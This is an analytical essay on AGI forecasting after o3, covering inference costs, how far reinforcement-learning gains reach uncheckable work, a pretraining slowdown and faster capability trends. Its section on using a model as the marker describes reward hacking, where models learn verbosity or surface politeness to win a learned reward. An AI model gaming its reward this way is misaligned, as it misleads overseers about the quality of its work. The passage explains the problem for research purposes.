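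Epoch AI, replying to a later article by Ord, argued that high costs are temporary because any given ability gets about five to ten times cheaper each year. It added two caveats. Companies often make a model cheaper by training a smaller one to imitate it, and the smaller models seem to be more fragile in ordinary use than one would expect from their benchmark scores. There is also probably a size below which no model can be good at long, varied tasks. If so, the cost of such tasks will stop falling earlier than the cost of puzzles.

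### Possible at any price, or cheaper than a person

The definition of AGI sets no limit on price, so a system that met it would count even if it cost a thousand times a person's wage. The near hypothesis would be true if such a system existed by 2031, even if hardly anyone could afford it. People who use "AGI" to mean that employers can save money by replacing staff with software should expect a later date, because their definition depends on price.

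How long an AGI would take to become competitive with people on cost depends on how fast its costs fall. If they fall fivefold a year, a system that costs a thousand times as much as a person becomes competitive after 4.3 years, and if they fall tenfold a year, after 3 years. An AGI that appeared at that price in 2030 would then undercut people in 2033 or 2034. On ARC-AGI-1, AI became competitive in only a little over a year, but developers had thousands of similar puzzles to practise on, and they will not have comparable practice material for every kind of work.

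A very expensive AI could still matter a great deal before then. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that poor returns to spending would hold back widespread use, but points out that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. It leaves open whether such thresholds exist. If they do, a $5 human solver is the wrong comparison, because nobody can hire a person to solve the problem at any price. AI research might be work of this kind, and a company that could automate some of it would have good reason to pay far more than a researcher's salary.

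For a forecaster in December 2024, the cost of the 87.5% score was a good reason to discount it. But discounting it is no reason to lower the estimate that raised a belief in near AGI from 32% to 39%, because that estimate used only the fact that a system had scored at least 75%. o3-preview did that with six samples, for $20 to $27 a puzzle at the two more plausible prices.

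## Whether the gains reach tasks whose answers cannot be checked

An AI that could do only checkable tasks, like those in ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, wouldn't be AGI, even if it solved them cheaply. So a forecaster in December 2024 had to guess whether a method that had produced huge gains on such tasks would also produce them in work that no program can grade, such as legal strategy, history or research planning.

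### Why the training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero involved about 5.3 million attempts. A program can mark that many numerical answers with very little computing time. If the attempts had been essays that took a person ten minutes each to mark, the marking would have taken about 880,000 hours, or a year's work for 440 people.

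*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, suggests how widely developers can use automatic marking. NVIDIA trained a small model on about 136,000 tasks in five areas. In mathematics the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In programming it was the fraction of tests that the model's code passed. Logic puzzles came with their own checking programs. NVIDIA kept only 25,000 of 274,000 science problems, because many had no usable solution or had one that disagreed with another model's answer.

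The fifth area was following instructions. One of the report's examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about machine learning. A program can check the number of paragraphs but not the quality of the essay.

Extra test-time compute is also harder to use on an essay than on a mathematics problem. A model can solve a mathematics problem many times and choose the most common answer, but this kind of voting doesn't work for essays because no two are identical. The extra compute has to go into longer reasoning, or into generating many drafts and using a model that can recognise the best one.

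### The dispute in December 2024

Sceptics in the comments under *o3* said that o1 was much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, at mathematics, but at best equal to it elsewhere. They based this mostly on their impressions from using the models, though OpenAI's own comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o had shown a similar pattern.

The sceptics' more important point was that reinforcement learning on mathematics may make mathematics scores a worse guide to a model's general ability, much as months of drilling for an exam make the results a worse guide to a pupil's education. When developers improved models by pretraining larger ones, mathematical and general ability rose together, so a better score was a fair sign of a generally better model. One commenter had seen no evidence either way on whether the two still rose together.

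One theory is that a model rewarded for valid proofs and working code may in effect learn an internal copy of the checker, which lets it notice and drop bad steps. No program can check a business plan, so the model has no comparable checker to copy.

One commenter illustrated this with a numerical example. Suppose a system has written five candidate answers whose true quality, out of 100, is 99.6, 99.4, 98, 97 and 96. If its own estimates of quality are off by about 0.5, it can't tell the best two apart. If they are off by about 0.05, it reliably picks the best. The commenter guessed that the error is tiny in mathematics, somewhat larger in programming and far larger in what the commenter called soft domains. If so, generating more candidates would soon stop helping with a business plan but keep helping with a proof.

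The best reply came from another commenter, who credited Tao Lin with the idea. The commenter argued that OpenAI had probably built a process that turns checkable tasks and computing power into skill at those tasks, and that nothing obvious would stop it at the human level. The commenter accepted an objection that where people have to write the problems, progress is limited by how many they write. But an AI far better than people at nearly everything checkable would be alarming even if it never improved at anything else.

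A good deal of AI research is checkable, which matters for AGI because an AI that was good only at checkable tasks might help researchers find out how to train for the rest. A program can measure whether a model trains faster or makes fewer errors. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of AlphaChip, a Google system trained by reinforcement learning to help design chips, which cut the wiring length in one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, an essay on o3, looked forward to the model's results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, because skill at that sort of work could speed up AI development.

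How much it would help depends on the work that stays slow. Suppose that 60% of a research project is checkable and AI does that part a hundred times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes

0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 100 = 0.406

of its former time, so research goes about 2.5 times as fast. If 90% of the project is checkable, research goes about 9 times as fast. The argument therefore needs nearly all of AI research to be checkable, unless the skills spread to choosing questions and interpreting results.

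### A model as the marker

Developers can replace the checking program with a second model. In the simplest version, the system writes a hundred business plans, and the training program rewards the one the second model rates highest.

A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, makes the second model's job easier. For a letter advising a tenant, it might give three points for finding the clause that allows an early exit, two for stating the deadline, two for recommending a course of action and three for inventing no legal cases. The second model judges each criterion separately, and deciding whether a letter states a deadline is much easier than deciding whether it is good advice. A letter that misses only the clause gets 7 out of 10, and the training program uses 0.7 as the reward.

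The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task well. *Scaling Up RL* reports that models trained against a learned reward model often become superficially polite or needlessly wordy, and NVIDIA used tasks with checkable answers partly to avoid this. SemiAnalysis reports that designing rewards for broader tasks has been called a "dark art".

DeepSeek's training method can amplify a small bias in the marker, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards across a model's 16 attempts at a task. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good essays, and the marker gives fifteen of them 0.70 and the other 0.71 because it is slightly longer. The longer essay then counts for +3.87, the same as the only correct answer among 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. If the marker favours length on every task, the model learns to write longer essays.

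One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that this reduced reward hacking. But they generated their arithmetic problems from known chains of calculation, so a program could check every step. For the tenant's letter, a person or model still has to judge whether each step makes sense.

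### Whether the training teaches anything new

The gains could also spread through general habits. R1-Zero learned to stop, say "wait" and reconsider a step, which might be as useful in a legal argument as in algebra. How much can spread this way depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. If it teaches new skills, they may be specific to the training tasks. If it mostly brings out skills the model already had from pretraining, it might do the same in other subjects, but only up to the level pretraining had reached.

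Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions up to hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems solved at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it, with 128 attempts at each problem.

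Training can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. For example, a hypothetical model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1% before training. After training, it might solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B.

| | Average score, 1 attempt | Average coverage, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

If the model makes 8 attempts per problem at each training step, as in one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, there is only an 8% chance that at least one attempt at B succeeds. The training program therefore has almost no successes on B to reward, and the changes that help with A can make the model even less likely to solve B.

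Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. The untrained model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, makes models more likely to find solutions they could already find and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. The measurements of coverage support this fairly well for the models tested. The stronger claim, that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, rests partly on an analysis of only two AIME problems. The training runs were also short by the standards of DeepSeek or OpenAI, and the study left open whether longer training would eventually beat the base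 model.

In a project called ProRL, NVIDIA's researchers had trained their small model for much longer and argued that this could teach it new reasoning in areas where the starting model was weak. Its average score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and by 54.8 in logic puzzles. But these scores are for single attempts, and the dispute is about how models perform when they are given many attempts.

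*The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom worked at NVIDIA, reports the missing test, with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

| Task | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph (hard version) | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Colouring a graph (hard version) | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
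| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Over about 3,400 questions, the later version of NVIDIA's model solved 48 that the starting model never had, and lost 175 that the starting model could solve. NVIDIA's researchers were right that new abilities can appear, and that they appear mainly outside mathematics, where 39 of the 48 lay. But they were rare. (The starting model had also learned from R1's answers, so it was already a kind of reasoning model, and the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining alone.)

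*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division. On the AIME, the untrained model eventually caught up with the trained models. On Zebra puzzles, which involve using a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained models could solve puzzles that the untrained model could not. The researchers suggest that pretraining text contains much less material like these puzzles than it does mathematics or code.

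Zhang and colleagues could test that explanation because they controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained very small models on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised coverage even on problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost never solved. But on problems of the lengths used in pretraining, no amount of reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 attempts. If Yue and colleagues mostly used problems similar to those in their models' pretraining data, which seems likely for school and competition mathematics, that would explain why they found no new abilities.

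*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports this. It selected 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Without that training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. Longer training did bring a modest real improvement, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after progress had seemed to stop.

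### What this implies for unchecked work

These results are encouraging for work that nobody can check automatically, although they are often taken as bad news for the near hypothesis because they suggest that reinforcement learning can't take a model far beyond its pretraining. If an untrained model gives good legal advice once in a hundred attempts, a client can't use it without knowing which attempt was good, but a model that gives good advice nine times in ten is useful even if its coverage is lower. Unchecked work therefore needs the kind of improvement seen here, where the success rate of the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%.

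Models have also been trained on an enormous amount of argument, advice and history, so there should be plenty of ability for reinforcement learning to bring out. In the cross-domain study, reinforcement learning on other subjects raised mathematics scores, which the researchers took as a sign that the models already had the ability. The same could happen with writing or planning, but only if training brings out the habits those tasks need. Practice in checking algebra may make a model more careful without making it any better at judging which argument will persuade a court.

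Zhang and colleagues' second experiment shows how little pretraining a subject needs before rewards in that subject start to work. They set the same arithmetic in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When pretraining contained none of the second context, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill there. When it contained 1%, even if only in the form of the simplest problems, the models learned to solve problems with 20 operations in that context. This is encouraging, because real pretraining text touches on nearly every kind of work. However, half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the second context, and the models earned rewards for solving them. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about subjects such as legal strategy and history, which are hard because they have no such rewards.

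### Office work, persuasion and research

By 2026, forecasters could look at results on office work instead of inferring the answer from puzzles. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of office tasks, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. People who work in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is how often they judge the model's work to be at least as good. Willison reports OpenAI's figures of 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which came out four months later.

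No program can mark these tasks, so the result counts against the strong form of the sceptical case. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the scores, and most jobs involve more than tasks with a clear brief and a single finished document. GPT-5.2 also differed from GPT-5 in several ways. Its training text ran eleven months later, to August 2025, and OpenAI said it made about half as many errors in reading charts and software screens, which would help with office work however well it reasoned. Both were reasoning models, so we can't tell from the jump from 38.8% to 70.9% how much reasoning training contributed.

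Persuasion can be checked, but only by trying it on people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This counts against the view, which a sceptic might have held in 2024, that AI would excel only where a program could mark the answer. But developers can use people's reactions as a reward, though this is slow and somewhat expensive, and pretraining also supplies a great deal of persuasive writing. AI therefore became very good at something outside mathematics and code, but the result doesn't show that the training method behind o3's gains was responsible.

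In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The AI did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of its results. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. Two projects are very few, and authors may be hard on a rival version of their own work. Still, the AI could do the work that tests can check but not the work that needed judgement, as sceptics had predicted in 2024. This also gives some reason to doubt that checkable skills alone could automate AI research, since failures in the unchecked work were enough to undermine both projects.

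### Which prediction has done better

Someone who expected AGI by 2031 should have predicted that within a few years the gains would reach tasks whose answers cannot be checked, though not all of them by 2026. Someone who expected AGI in the late 2030s should have predicted the same at a slower pace. Someone who thought language models were a dead end should have predicted large gains in mathematics and code but little elsewhere. The probabilities in this table are guesses at what each person should have assigned, in December 2024, to the two clearest results.

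| Result by late 2026 | AGI by 2031 | AGI in the late 2030s | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least equals professionals in most comparisons on office tasks | 80% | 65% | 25% |
| Experts reject AI's attempts at open-ended research | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Both | 52% | 52% | 24% |

The last row multiplies the other two, which assumes that the two results are independent on each view. Together, the results were about half as probable on the dead-end view as on the others. They leave the relative odds of 2031 and the late 2030s unchanged, because the success in office work and the failure in research cancel out. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's GDPval figures should put the three probabilities in the first row closer together, and anyone who thinks two research projects prove little should do the same in the second.

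The progress in office work may have come from reasoning training, newer text or better reading of charts. Which of these caused it matters a great deal for judging how much o3's scores showed in 2024, but not for predicting AGI. If most of the progress came from something other than reasoning training, the sceptics may have been right that o3's skill was narrow but wrong about how soon AI would do well at office work.

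Their objection is no reason to lower the estimates made from the 2024 results, though. Those estimates were based only on the probability that a model would do so well on tasks with checkable answers, and they included a fair chance that the dead-end view was right even if a model did. Discounting the scores for being narrow would therefore count the objection twice.

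## Whether a new method means the old one was stalling

A company with limited computing power has most reason to look for a new method when the old one starts to yield smaller improvements. If that is why OpenAI developed o1, then o1 was evidence both that developers had found another way to improve their models and that progress from pretraining was slowing. A forecaster who accounts for the new method but not the slowdown would then expect AGI too soon.

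Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?* argues that "the very need for new approaches reveals the extent of the problem." Chollet thought that no amount of extra compute would have got o3's results out of GPT-4. He pointed out in ARC Prize's report that ordinary language models, however large, still scored far below what simple brute-force programs had managed on ARC-AGI years before. Ord made a milder version of the argument in his Forethought article. He wrote that attempts to scale up training had run into challenges since GPT-4, that much larger models had therefore not yet appeared, and that developers had recently begun to scale up test-time compute.

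Chollet's claim is about what pretraining could achieve on one kind of puzzle at any scale, while Ord's is about how hard it had become to do more pretraining. Ord's claim could be true simply because companies were short of chips.

### Did the disappointments come first?

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models. By 21 November, TIME magazine had published Booth's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024).

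But the work behind o1 began before these reports. The press was already writing about Q* a year earlier, so OpenAI can't have started looking for a new method because of the disappointments of late 2024.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three critics of AI hype, argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that the old way of scaling had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because those had already used most of the readily available data. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years before they wrote. If they were right, a company could have known in 2023 that it would soon need a new method, long before an expensive training run confirmed it.

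Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that o1 helps to explain why the reports appeared when they did. A company with a reasoning model could admit to trouble with pretraining and save face by saying that it was switching to test-time compute. Once one company had admitted it, the others could do so more easily. If they are right, the three reports are weaker evidence that pretraining was stalling than three independent ones would be.

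Nor did the reports settle what had gone wrong. Narayanan and colleagues accept that several companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but they give three possible reasons:

- The training runs had technical faults, for example because it is hard to keep a run going across several data centres.
- The larger models were hardly better than GPT-4.
- The larger models were hardly better at first, and the developers were still trying to improve them with further training.

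Only the last two would mean that pretraining was producing smaller gains. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that it was too early to say pretraining had reached its limit, because outsiders didn't know which ideas the companies had tried. Training on YouTube videos, not just their transcripts, might help a great deal or not at all.

They were equally unimpressed by insiders who had changed their minds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had promoted scaling when OpenAI needed to raise money for it. By late 2024 he was saying the age of scaling was over, but by then he ran a start-up that had much less capital and needed to convince investors it could still compete.

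### A hundred times cheaper

A company can have a good reason to switch methods even if the old one works as well as ever. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures that show how. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that from about September 2024, tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining. The extra cost is very different:

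tripling pretraining: 3 × $200 million − $200 million = $400 million

tripling post-training: 3 × $2 million − $2 million = $4 million

Any sensible company would put its next few million dollars into post-training, even if another $400 million of pretraining still bought as much improvement as before. So the switch shows that reinforcement learning gave a better return, but not that the return on pretraining had fallen, let alone to zero.

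Scaling up reasoning training can't stay this cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are increasing the compute for it tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling reasoning training would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought such growth could continue for little more than a year, and that companies would then return to larger pretraining runs.

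Companies were also short of chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for around three months, and the newer H100 is about three times as good. Another hundredfold step in the same time would therefore take

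25,000 × 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, which it also needed for serving customers and running experiments. He thinks a hundredfold increase in computing capacity every two years is unrealistic, because it would require tenfold growth each year. He considers the same increase every three years, or roughly fivefold annual growth, ambitious but possible. This slowdown comes from the time it takes to build data centres, and larger models might still have been much better.

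### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the closest thing to a public test of more pretraining, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. The notes in *GPT 4.5* also list a high price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices given for GPT-4o.

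*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares GPT-4.5's benchmark scores with those expected from its pretraining compute. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so differences between them come mostly from compute rather than better algorithms. The essay uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then projects from GPT-4 to a model with ten times as much. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the projected scores.

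On this evidence, people were disappointed partly because they expected a full generation's improvement from a tenfold increase in compute, which on a logarithmic scale is only half of a generation's hundredfold increase. By then they could also compare GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which were much better at mathematics and code. But the line is a low standard. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and if algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, its tenfold increase in compute was equivalent to about a 90-fold increase. A model with that advantage should have been well above the line. GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped working, but it doesn't show that progress was going as planned.

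GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match a model that would have cost $202 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was in a hurry because of its competitors, and that applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long or needed too many experiments.

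These are outside estimates, and they cover only the final training run. Projections put OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so it had not given up on compute. OpenAI would probably have made the same choice whether pretraining was stalling or was just the more expensive option that year. The choices it and its competitors made once reinforcement learning had also become expensive are better evidence.

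### The return to pretraining

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. Over the same period, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from scaling up pretraining. If so, part of what looked like a limit of pretraining was a problem specific to OpenAI. The Information likewise attributed the quality of Google's Gemini 3 to better pretraining, an area where OpenAI had struggled. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix bugs in its pretraining. Its later article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining another model, codenamed Spud.

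The most striking case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which improved unusually sharply on the company's previous best model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause, and that the model took around 10²⁷ calculations to train. GPT-5 would have needed about that many to keep up the old trend, and Josh You had not expected a pretraining run of that size before 2027. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* calculated that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations, so the guess is feasible, but it is still a guess based on how many chips Anthropic could get. Anthropic credited human research and would not give details.

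These reports fit a pause in progress from pretraining better than an end to it. They don't refute Chollet, because the Mythos model was also a reasoning model and nobody has published a test of its pretrained model without the reasoning training. A better pretrained model also gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward, so the success of o1 may have made further pretraining more valuable.

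### One curve or several

How much a slowdown in pretraining matters depends on how a person expects AI to reach AGI. If they expect a single method to get there, any slowdown in that method delays AGI. They may instead expect a series of methods that each work well for a while, then level off and give way to the next. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord compares this to Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, whose steady line may really be a stack of S-shaped curves. On this view, every method eventually stalls, and continued progress depends on whether another arrives in time.

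Ord doesn't think anyone can count on that. He expects growth in compute to matter about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards. In early 2026, he thought reinforcement learning had room for about one more tenfold increase before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps another after that. He also argues that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Roughly, this is because pretraining corrects the model at every token, while R1-Zero got its reward only after a whole chain of thought, which could run to thousands of tokens.

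Narayanan and colleagues had a similar worry. About a decade earlier, researchers had hoped reinforcement learning would lead to AGI after it mastered many Atari games, but the techniques didn't generalise beyond narrow areas such as games. Narayanan's group also thought pretraining had been unusually convenient, because developers only had to add data, parameters and compute. They expected further progress with test-time compute to require new ideas, which would make it less predictable.

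A toy example with invented numbers shows what one new method is worth to someone who believes in a series. Suppose AGI needs four more methods as important as o1's, and they arrive at random, one every five years on average. The expected wait is

4 methods × 5 years = 20 years.

When a new method arrives, three are left, and at one every five years the wait falls to 15 years. The wait falls further if the arrival also changes the estimated rate. Suppose the five-year average came from two methods in ten years. A third method in the eleventh year raises the rate to three in eleven years, or one every 3.7 years, and the wait falls to 11 years.

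| | Methods still needed | Average gap | Expected wait | Chance of AGI within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 4 | 5 years | 20 years | 5% |
| After it, at the same rate | 3 | 5 years | 15 years | 17% |
| After it, at the higher rate | 3 | 3.7 years | 11 years | 30% |

The rise from 5% to 17% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, far more than the 1.4 estimated earlier for o1. The ratio is so high because the example assumes that the new method was certainly one of the four and that it arrived at random. If methods arrived exactly every five years, one that arrived on time would not change the expected date of AGI. The expected wait would fall from 20 years to 15, but only because five years had passed. Someone who had expected o1 was closer to this position.

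### Why the same news moves people in opposite directions

Pretraining alone may also be enough to reach AGI, with no new method. Suppose that it would then take six years, and that otherwise AGI needs the four methods above. Suppose also that a method like o1's was three times as likely to arrive when it did if pretraining is not enough, because companies would have looked harder for one. The rate in the table is still one method every five years, and the numbers are again invented.

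| | Expects pretraining to be enough | Expects to wait for new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that pretraining is enough, before | 75% | 10% |
| Expected wait, before | 9.5 years | 18.6 years |
| Belief that pretraining is enough, after | 50% | 4% |
| Expected wait, after | 10.5 years | 14.7 years |

The first person's wait gets a year longer, because they have lost confidence in the quick route and the slow route has not shortened enough to make up for it. The second person never had much confidence in the quick route to lose, so the new method shortens their wait by about four years.

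The first person's result depends on using a factor of three. With a factor of 1.5, their wait falls from 9.5 years to 9, and it gets longer only if the factor is above about 1.9. A factor that high is hard to justify from o1 alone, because the ideas behind o1 had been around for years, and a method that improved models for a hundredth of the extra cost was worth developing however well pretraining was doing. The stalling argument therefore weakens the good news about o1 but probably doesn't cancel it, even for someone who had relied on pretraining. The unreleased models of November 2024 gave that person more reason to worry, and would have been bad news even if OpenAI had never built o1.

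## A single jump or a faster rate of progress

A new training method can raise scores once, after which progress continues at its old speed, or it can make scores rise faster for years. If progress speeds up for only a few years and then returns to its old speed, the gain looks like a single large jump on a chart that covers a long enough period.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how much the difference matters to a forecast. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini onwards. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the second line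 was already 4.7 points above the first.

Suppose that AGI arrives when the index reaches 200. That number is invented, and nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to AGI. The dates in this table follow from Epoch AI's two lines:

| What happens from September 2024 | Index reaches 200 |
|---|---|
| Old rate, no jump | Early 2035 |
| Jump, then the old rate | Mid-2034 |
| Jump, two years at the faster rate, then the old rate | Early 2032 |
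| Jump, three years at the faster rate, then the old rate | Late 2030 |
| Jump, then the faster rate for good | Early 2029 |

The jump alone brings the date forward by nine months. A lasting speed-up brings it forward by more than five years on top of that, and each year at the faster rate is worth about 15 months. In this example, the near hypothesis is true if the speed-up lasts three years and narrowly false if it lasts two.

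Nobody could have told a single jump from a faster rate of progress in December 2024. Only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, had set records on the index by then. A line through their scores rises by 23 points a year, but the 90% intervals around those scores are 5 and 3 points wide, so the slope would have been too uncertain to use for forecasting.

### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

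By 2026 there was enough data to try. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this measure)
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
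- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

The mathematics index shows how tests of different difficulty can share one scale. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chose the values that best fit the formula

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

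If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models.

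However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The data therefore can't show whether progress sped up once, around the time of o1, or has been speeding up gradually, in which case it should keep accelerating.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no sign of a speed-up, since a single straight line predicted its data best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't directed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies have used a great deal of reinforcement learning. If WeirdML is the better guide to work that models weren't trained for, the speed-up covers fewer kinds of work than the ECI suggests. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so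 a change of slope would be hard to detect.

### METR's time horizons

METR's figures show a larger speed-up than Epoch AI's index. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year instead of 3.6-fold.

In March 2026 METR corrected the horizons of recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. That hardly affects the trend, because at the faster rate a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress.

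A more serious problem is that METR no longer has enough long tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It would be hard to tell a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60. METR's series is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, but it can't show whether the speed-up lasted through 2026.

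### A bend that came before o1

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI makes it harder to credit o1 with the faster progress, because the estimated speed-up came before o1's release. Epoch used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 to estimate when the best ECI score began to rise faster. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the slope increased by about 90%, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. OpenAI released o1-preview five months later. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the release.

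Part of the explanation may lie in the method. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the bend, which rules out a jump. If there really was a jump in September 2024, the fit has to make room for it by bending earlier. The size of this effect follows from the separate lines for reasoning and other models. Traced backwards, the steeper line meets the shallower one when it has lost its lead of 4.7 points, at a rate of 14.2 − 6.4 = 7.8 points a year:

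4.7 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

That puts the meeting point in early February 2024. So if o1 brought both a jump and a steeper slope, the trend could appear to bend seven months before o1's release.

But progress also sped up that spring among models without reasoning training. GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024, scored only 1.4 points more on the ECI than GPT-4 had 13 months before. Over the next 11 months, the best score among such models rose by 10 points, or about 11 a year. METR's older results, which Epoch AI reproduces, have a similar pattern. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6 minutes in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October, more than o1-preview's 22.

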